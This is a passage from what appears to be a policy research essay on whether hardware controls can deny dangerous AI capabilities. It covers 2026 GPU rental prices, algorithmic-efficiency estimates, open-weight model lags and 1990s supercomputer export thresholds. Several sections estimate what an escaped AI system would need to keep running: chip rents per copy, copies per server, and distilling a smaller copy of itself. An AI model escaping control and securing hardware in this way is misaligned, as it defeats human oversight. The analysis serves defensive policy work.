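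Chip prices also exclude the server, network, building and electricity. Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost for now. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 report by a chip research firm, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about $1,460 of electricity a year, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

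But energy efficiency seems to improve more slowly than price. A 2019 study of more than 4,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI cites, found that operations per watt doubled only every three to four years. If both trends continued for ten years, the chips for a given amount of computing power would cost about a fiftieth as much but still draw about a seventh of the power. Large hidden data centers might therefore remain easy to notice for some time after their chips had become cheap.

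### The shortage of 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips replaced them. The rent on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025, but by March 2026 it had risen to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys over 100 buyers and sellers each month. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from an active market. By mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the $1.70 rent had followed the 49% trend, it would have been $1.14 by then. The indexes use different methods, but the gap between $1.14 and the reported prices is too large for that to explain.

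H100 rental prices vary widely by provider. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rates from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. But rents are clearly rising. On Nvidia's earnings call of November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on the H100's generation of chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. 王 and 谭 (2026) also report the B300 increase in *直击英伟达财报电话会*, a Chinese article on the call.

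Only the oldest chips kept getting cheaper to rent. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, median advertised rents rose between October 2024 and November 2026 from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. Rents for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and the newest group includes a consumer card, the RTX 5090, so the exact amounts don't mean much.

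Buyers did no better than renters. Dealers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 card in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a post by a company that rents out GPUs. The card was no cheaper than in 2025, even though it is two generations old. Gamers may be paying more too. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that Gigabyte and Asus raised the cost price of cards such as the RTX 5080 from November, but this is weak evidence because the publisher labels the item as machine-written.

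Demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips, and memory was especially scarce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. In early 2026, contract prices for ordinary memory, which servers also need, were four to five times as high as a year before, according to SemiAnalysis. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, reports that the price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, had risen by over 600% by February. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or canceled new data centers, which left even fewer chips to rent. Tom's Hardware quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory would take about 30% of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2026, up from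 8% in 2023 and 2024.

### A pause or a reversal

Some evidence suggests the shortage is temporary. Spot rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 28% from May to November 2026, while prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and only 14% for 24-month contracts, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that customers expect rents to ease eventually. Price-performance was nearly flat during the GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024, but it improved rapidly afterward.

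New chips also still seem to offer more computing power per dollar, although the evidence is crude. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If spending on other companies' chips grew at the same rate, a dollar bought about 19% more computing power than a year earlier. Google's chip orders probably grew faster than Nvidia's revenue, in which case the true figure is lower.

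The shortage could still last for years. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis expects high-bandwidth memory to remain scarce through 2027. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mostly for memory over several years, according to 王 and 谭. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Epoch AI expects the most advanced manufacturing to become a tighter bottleneck, because Rubin chips need a newer process than Blackwell did.

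All this looks much more like a long pause than a reversal. Prices rose because buyers wanted more chips than factories could make, and the chips themselves kept improving. If price-performance stood still for two years and then grew by 49% a year again, the shelf life in the earlier example would lengthen by two years without algorithmic progress, but by only about four months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. While chip rents were rising, the price customers paid per token fell by almost 60% between May and November 2026, according to Kress.

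The shortage makes hardware more expensive for an escaped system, but not unaffordable. With three dozen H100s per copy, as assumed earlier, running one copy for a year would cost about $536,000 at the October 2025 rent and $864,000 at the rent a year later. Finding the chips might be harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left.

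But the shortage has also led some customers to sublet parts of their clusters, which makes it harder to know who is using a chip. The shortage comes from record demand, and the number of chips in the world is still growing, which by Goodman and colleagues' reasoning makes them harder to control. If demand drops later, many of these chips could reach the second-hand market at once.

### How much further chips can improve

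Physical limits could slow progress for much longer than a shortage. For decades, chips got cheaper per operation mainly because manufacturers made transistors smaller. The smallest parts of a transistor are now at most dozens of atoms across, and each new manufacturing process costs more and shrinks the circuits by less than the last. On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. Voltages can't drop much further, so packing transistors more tightly makes a chip hotter. Manufacturers have made up for this partly by using more silicon. A Blackwell GPU, for example, joins two large chips in one package, which makes each GPU faster but doesn't by itself make an operation cheaper.

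Chips are still very far from the most basic physical limit on energy use. By the laws of thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At the 1,250 watts per chip implied by Sastry and colleagues' figures, an H100 at full speed uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per 16-bit operation, more than 400 million times as much. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, that leaves room for a 400,000-fold improvement. Ordinary transistors can't get near this limit because they need enough voltage to keep signals clear of noise, and chips spend much of their energy moving data along wires. Engineers are trying to shorten those wires by putting memory next to the arithmetic circuits, but most of the remaining improvement would probably require a different kind of device.

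The long-run trend suggests that chips will keep getting cheaper per operation. The price-performance of computer processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, according to a 2019 estimate by the research group AI Impacts that Epoch AI cites. The trend continued as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. But that is an increase of only 35% a year. If progress in AI chips slowed to that rate, the 260-fold fall in cost would take 18.6 years through hardware improvements alone.

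If a hard limit kept chips from ever becoming more than 50 times as cost-effective as they are now, better hardware alone could not produce a 260-fold fall in cost. Algorithms would have to supply at least another factor of 5.2. Capabilities that need a lot of computing power even with the best possible algorithms would stay expensive permanently. But chips improving at 49% a year would take almost ten years to reach that limit.

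## How much hardware a given capability needs

Better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing hardware. In the earlier examples, a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency shortened the shelf life far more than cheaper chips did. But that rate comes from a statistical study with a very wide margin of error, and developers with little hardware may benefit much less than the leading companies. More direct evidence is that by 2025, a gaming card could run models that scored as well as the world's best had 6 to 12 months before. However, a good score on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, doesn't guarantee that a model can do long and difficult work.

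### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, because once every new model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the score depends on the difference:

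score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α determines how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 benchmark scores. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

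To separate algorithms from compute, they had to know how much capability extra compute buys when the algorithms stay the same. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families were useful for this, since each contains models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way. Within a family, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training operations, F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, and among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as many operations, or nearly six times. So each year, reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as many operations as the year before.

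The result depends heavily on k, which differs across the three families. The table shows the yearly gain each implies, with 95% intervals, and how it would change the example in which the cost has to fall 260-fold and chips improve by 49% a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Shelf life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 2.8 (2.1–5.1) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 3.1 (2.1–13.9) |
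| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 1.6 (1.3–2.4) |

Ho and colleagues can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a high rate, and they trust it less than the others. Without it, the estimate would be fourfold or fivefold a year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold a year. Sixfold is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the shelf life could be twice or half as long as a plan based on it assumes.

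### Training runs under 10²⁶ operations

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a record of how well the company's models predict text before the later stages of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error, according to a LessWrong forum thread (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

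About 39,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would make up about 0.26% of the world's stock of AI compute in January 2026. Renting them for the 100 days at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 per chip-hour would cost $256 million.

The limit of 10²⁶ is only five times the estimate for GPT-4. With Ho and colleagues' average k, five times the compute raises capability by 0.27. But GPT-5 was already 1.05 above GPT-4 in 2025, and a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be better still. If algorithms supplied the remaining 0.78, they improved at least a hundredfold in about three years, or nearly fivefold a year. The LLaMA 2 value of k gives 3.4-fold a year. This estimate fits the lower rates in the table much better than the higher ones, though it isn't an independent check because k comes from the same study.

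Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the smaller Opus 4 models, so outsiders' estimates of training compute can be several times too high. Other companies may also need more compute than Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. He says that legal thresholds at 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

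A final training run also accounts for only a small part of a leading company's computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent the chips for 39 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Much of that money presumably pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Anyone who can copy a finished method doesn't need to run those experiments.

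### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms save the same share of compute in small training runs as in large ones, because they didn't have enough data to test this. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and coauthors had looked for changes in how performance scales with model size and data, and judged them negligible. They estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

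Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those gains by experiment. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total was less than 100 times as efficient.

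Most of the missing gains depend on scale. Today's language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. They replaced LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with performance, from 7.9-fold at a modest level to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate a 352-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

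The other large gain came from correcting how developers used additional compute. They used to spend too much of it on making the model bigger and too little on training it with more text. The mistake hardly matters in a small run, but at the 2023 scale it wastes nearly three quarters of the compute, so correcting it gives a 3.7-fold gain. The remaining improvements contribute another factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360, which is much closer to 22,000 but still several times smaller.

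Small developers benefit less from some algorithms, such as mixture of experts. This design saves calculation by passing each token through only a few parts of the network. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, supposes, with invented numbers, that it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The small developer then saves 9% of its compute, and the large one saves 75%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a limiting case, in which better algorithms add nothing once a developer lacks the compute to use them.

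A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is less than 52% a year, about the same as the recent rate for hardware. If that rate applied to an adversary, the shelf life in the 260-fold example would be 6.9 years instead of 2.5. This would greatly strengthen the case for compute denial, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

The "small" scales at which Gundlach and colleagues measured the lowest gains were 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 at 30% of its peak does 10¹⁶ operations in 34 seconds. A single server with eight H100s does 7.5 × 10²² in a year, almost six times the scale at which the researchers calculate a 3,360-fold gain. Any adversary worth worrying about can therefore benefit from transformers. It can miss out on newer methods only if their gains require a much larger scale. The experiments provide little evidence about that, because the largest models had 29 million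 parameters and the researchers studied nothing invented after 2023.

A developer slightly behind the leaders also loses little of the efficiency gained from new algorithms. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new algorithms are about three times as efficient as the old ones. At the previous year's scale, the new algorithms would still have been 2.5 times as efficient. The much larger differences that Gundlach and colleagues found come from comparing training runs that differ a millionfold in size.

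The saving that matters for a fixed capability is the saving at the scale it needs. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train. A method that is four times as efficient at that scale cuts the requirement to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for everyone, including people who can't yet afford that much computing. As the requirement falls, though, the remaining gains may get smaller. If the cost in the 260-fold example fell at the fast rate for the first factor of 26, and algorithms then improved by only 50% a year, the shelf life would be 4.4 years. The remaining factor of 10 would take about twice as long as the first factor of 26.

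Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for improvements that help at any scale. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They combined a better way to encode word order, a method for keeping the network's internal values in a steady range, and a faster implementation. Together, these made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient to train and the larger one 1.8 times. Sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute the smaller model needed but made little difference to the larger one. The runs were short, and the numbers are probably rough. Still, the first set of improvements helped the smaller model more, so the biggest developer doesn't always gain the most from an improvement.

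Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop it. Their main real-world example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100. Meta had used 30.8 million H100 hours for a model that performed no better. DeepSeek's total equals about 1,160 chips running for 100 days. DeepSeek also used a mixture of experts, a method that Sanderson and colleagues say helps mainly at large scale, so the scale needed may be fairly modest.

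Small developers have more trouble discovering such methods than using them. Anyone who had tested sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, contrary to Barnett's conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, because Barnett measured the compute used to develop a method, which can be small even if nobody can tell how good the method is until they try it in a large run. Either way, an adversary who can read about other people's results avoids most of the problem of discovering methods.

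### A gaming card and last year's frontier

The hardware needed to run a finished model has to be estimated separately from the hardware needed to train it. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind, measuring how long the small models took to match a score that a frontier model had already reached. The lag was 6 to 12 months for models that fit on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500.

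The comparison used four measures. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, while LMArena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Epoch AI counted models with up to 40 billion parameters as small enough for an RTX 5090, and its chart for that card shows a lag of seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still uses the August 2025 figure for consumer hardware but lists newer estimates for open-weight models of any size.

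Recent price declines make fast progress on a small card plausible. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. If better hardware accounted for a factor of 1.49 a year, everything else accounted for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. That remainder includes both more efficient models and competition between sellers, so the technical gain is somewhat smaller. But these prices are for running models, which is what an escaped system with its own weights would need to do.

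### How large models become small ones

Storing the parameters with less precision is the simplest way to fit a model onto a smaller machine. At 16 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 20, which fits in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one and keeps a scaling factor for each small group of parameters to limit the error. The rounded model is usually a little worse than the original. Rounding can't go much further, for the same reason that chips can't keep getting faster by using shorter numbers.

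Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a large one. The large model, called the teacher, answers many questions, and the small model, called the student, learns to give the same answers. The student can also learn from the teacher's estimates of how likely each possible next word was, which contain more information than the word the teacher chose. A student often ends up much better than a model of the same size that learned only from ordinary text.

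Neoteric, a blog about running AI locally, credits distillation and longer training for the strength of Alibaba's small Qwen models. It reports that Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, is better at coding than the older Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 15 times as many. This is weak evidence for general ability because it comes from one blog and covers one kind of task.

A distilled model needs little hardware to run, but somebody had to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because counting only the compute used to train the student makes algorithms look more efficient than they are. For denial, it matters most who has access to a teacher. A small group can use an open-weight model or collect answers from a commercial one. An escaped system could use itself as the teacher, if it could find enough hardware to train the student.

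### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are too large for a gaming graphics card, but anyone with a server can run them. How far they lag behind the best proprietary models depends a good deal on the measure used.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and proprietary models in December 2026, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted from each proprietary model's public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the leading companies' internal models is therefore probably longer.

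In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend in another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't believe the projection. When he repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed over time. Raschka's figure for December 3 is 93 days.

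Open-weight models lag further behind proprietary ones on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, which matter more to an escaped system than science questions do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on these tasks, performs as well as the best proprietary models did six to seven months earlier.

| Models and measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
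|---|---|---|
| One consumer card, four measures (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Open-weight models, average (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open-weight models, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, progress index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

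All these lags could be underestimates, because developers can tune a model to score well on familiar tests. Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open models, so the practical lag for a gaming card may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also think it is a mistake to judge models of all periods by one set of benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work. Open-weight models may therefore have been further behind in early 2025 than their scores suggested. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

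A short lag is also weak evidence of whether a small group could train such a model. Large companies like Amazon train the leading open-weight models and choose to give them away. If they stopped releasing them, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would start to grow.

### How many copies fit on one machine

Memory sets a rough limit on how many copies of a model a machine can hold. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, and it uses 3 billion of them for each token. According to Neoteric, it fits in 22 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per parameter. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), so it can hold one copy, with 10 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on.

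Amazon Ergo is far larger, with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. All of them have to stay in memory because the model may use any of them for the next token. At 4 bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes. Eighteen gaming cards would be just enough to hold them, but the slow connections between ordinary cards would be a serious handicap.

For servers, the table uses Nvidia's memory figures of 80 gigabytes for an H100 and 288 for a B300. It allows 32 gigabytes for each copy of Qwen, as on the gaming card. Each copy of Qwen runs on a single chip, while each copy of Ergo is spread over several.

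| Machine | Total memory | Copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Copies of Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1 | 0 |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 16 | 1 |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 72 | 4 |

A single copy of Ergo fits on eight H100s with only 90 gigabytes left for everything else, and it wouldn't fit if Ergo needed 5 bits per parameter, as Qwen does. Four copies fit on eight B300s with only 26 gigabytes to spare for each, and at 8 bits per parameter just two would fit.

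Even so, this is much less hardware than the three dozen chips per copy assumed earlier for an escaped system. If the system were about Ergo's size and worked well enough at 4 bits, 1,500 H100s could run 187 copies instead of about forty. At the October 2026 rent, each copy would cost about $192,000 a year instead of $864,000. The leading proprietary models could be larger than Ergo, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

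### Long tasks and research

A machine can do more tasks at once than it holds copies of a model, because several tasks can share one set of parameters. Each task still needs its own memory for the text it has read and written so far. This memory grows with the length of the task, and models differ greatly in how much they need. If each token takes up 20 kilobytes, a task of 100,000 tokens needs 2 gigabytes. The gaming card running Qwen could then handle five such tasks at once, but it would run out of memory on a single task of more than 500,000 tokens. Eight B300s, with one set of parameters on each chip, could handle more than a thousand of the shorter tasks.

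The benchmarks behind the consumer-card estimate mostly test short answers, so they miss this difference. An agent that works on a large program for days has to keep track of far more text than a model answering a science question. If memory runs short, it may have to drop or summarize the older text, and then it can lose track of what it was doing. Speed also matters because an agent often has to finish one step before starting the next.

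Qwen's design helps with speed because the graphics card has to read only about 1.9 gigabytes of parameters for each token. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so memory speed would allow up to 950 tokens per second on a single short task. Real speeds are much lower, and they fall further as the text gets longer.

Some recent progress has also shifted the need for hardware from training to inference, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but requires much more computation per answer. A small card can run such a model and eventually get the same score as a data center, but it takes far longer on each problem. That delay would be a serious problem for a codebreaker with a deadline, while an escaped system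 might have more time unless people were looking for it.

AI research needs more than many copies of a model working in parallel. A thousand copies of a small model like Qwen could read papers and write code, but they might still fail at a problem that is too hard for any one of them. They would also need chips to test their ideas. Eight H100s, barely enough to run one copy of Ergo, would take more than 1,300 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. By 2030, the same chips could train an equally good model in about a year if algorithms improved sixfold a year and those gains applied to runs on a single server. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, training would still take more than 260 years.

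## Supercomputer thresholds, 1992 to 2022

Between 1992 and 2002, the US government raised its export threshold for computers from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), almost a thousandfold, because ordinary machines kept reaching it. No other legal limit on computing power has as long a history. The record also includes a 1995 forecast that can now be checked against what happened.

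### From a list of machines to a number

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 to keep Western technology from helping the armed forces of the Eastern Bloc. Until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval for nearly every computer they sold to a communist country. Personal computers made that impractical because companies around the world were making millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first generation of personal computers, including the IBM PC-XT.

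Supercomputers were still rare, and only American and Japanese companies made the best ones. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports together. For seven years, according to Goodman and colleagues, they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. Manufacturers found the decisions arbitrary because the governments never published their terms. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition: a supercomputer was any computer that could do 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a machine from the 1970s. In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department published the definition in February 1992.

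Officials using a list had to decide about each new machine, but a numerical threshold legally made every workstation that reached 195 MTOPS a supercomputer, even if no one thought it dangerous. A year later President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, which made workstations, and an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. In September 1993 his administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS. Japan agreed to only 1,500, which became the American threshold in February 1994.

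### Eight thresholds in ten years

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically impossible. The arguments were mostly about tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Without a license, civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000.

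The table shows the general definition of a supercomputer for 1992 and 1994, and after that the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3. Most of the dates and figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. From 1999 on, the dates are announcement dates.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
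| February 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The threshold rose 27-fold in the six years from 1996 to 2002, an average of 73% a year, or a doubling roughly every 15 months. But the rise was uneven. The threshold stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then quadrupled in about 13 months and tripled less than five months after that.

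In 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Even the slowest of these had 30 times the performance that defined a supercomputer in 1992, and exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in China in 1998 would have required a license. They also write that the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. An ordinary desktop in 2004 had at least six times the Cray's performance.

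The price of a given level of performance fell even more. In 1995 a 7,000-MTOPS computer cost several million dollars, and manufacturers had sold only a few dozen worldwide. Nine years later a desktop could do as many operations per second. If the 1995 machine cost $2 million and the desktop $2,000, to take round numbers, the price fell a thousandfold, or a little more than twofold every year. AI chips improve by only about 49% a year. In the shelf-life formula, a 260-fold fall in cost through hardware alone would take 7.2 years at the older rate and 13.9 at the newer one. The comparison overstates how closely the desktop matched the supercomputer, though, because MTOPS leaves out memory and the fast links between processors, which were much of what a supercomputer's buyer paid for.

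### Checking the forecast of 1995

Goodman and colleagues had estimated the lower bound of controllability for each year to 1997 and, more roughly, for the end of the decade. The table shows their estimates next to the legal threshold.

| Date | Forecast of the lower bound (MTOPS) | Legal threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 7,000 |
| End of 1999 | over 16,000 | 12,300 |

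They warned that few detailed projections would stay accurate for much more than a year and advised the government to review the threshold at least annually. They expected a limit of 7,000 to remain workable until the end of 1996 or early 1997. The government chose that figure for civilian buyers and kept it until 1999. If the forecast was right, officials spent more than two years requiring licenses for machines they could no longer control.

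The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was even harder to defend, because Goodman and colleagues thought that everything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable. When GAO asked officials in 1998 how they had chosen 2,000, they could neither explain nor document the decision.

The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge because nobody measured the lower bound directly. Officials raised the threshold to 20,000 in February 2000, which fits a lower bound of "over 16,000" at the end of 1999 quite well. But the two figures aren't independent, because two of the three researchers behind the forecast also wrote the 1998 follow-up study. According to a catalog entry for CISAC's report, that study was much of the basis for the 1999 changes.

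The forecast looks too low when compared with clusters. GAO reported that by May 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than four times the forecast for the end of that year. The figure came from a committee of industry and government experts that advised the Commerce Department, and the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory confirmed it in February 2000.

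Goodman and colleagues had excluded clusters from their forecast because of their slow networks. In the trials they cited, clusters had matched integrated machines on many programs, but only with up to about sixteen workstations. The 70,000 figure therefore doesn't refute a forecast that left clusters out, but it does mean that by 1999 their lower bound covered only part of what a determined buyer could get. They had partly expected this and had asked for a separate study of networked computers.

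The forecast also fits the later thresholds badly. If the lower bound rose from 4,200 in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, it doubled about every 28 months and would have reached about 29,000 by the start of 2002. The government's new threshold was 190,000, more than six times as high. The lower bound may have started rising faster, since manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine, and officials may also have raised the threshold past it. In 2002 GAO objected that buyers in countries of concern could now import computers they had had trouble building themselves, those between the old limit of 85,000 and the new one. This suggests that officials raising the threshold past the lower bound explains at least part of the gap.

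### Processors for the mass market

A single product, Intel's Itanium processor, reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium had 6,500 MTOPS, nearly as much as the 1996 rule had allowed for a whole computer. A popular server with 32 of them had 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new threshold.

In August 2000, officials had similarly relied on what the industry expected to sell within the next six months, according to GAO. Manufacturers said an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. Companies planned to make tens of thousands of these chips and systems per month.

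This was a much looser standard than the one from 1995. Goodman and colleagues had allowed up to two years after a model's first shipment, but by 2000 the government was giving up on controlling machines before they had shipped. Two years was probably far too long when sales were tens of thousands a month. But some of the larger configurations, such as servers with 32 processors, must have sold in much smaller numbers, even though the processors themselves were commodities.

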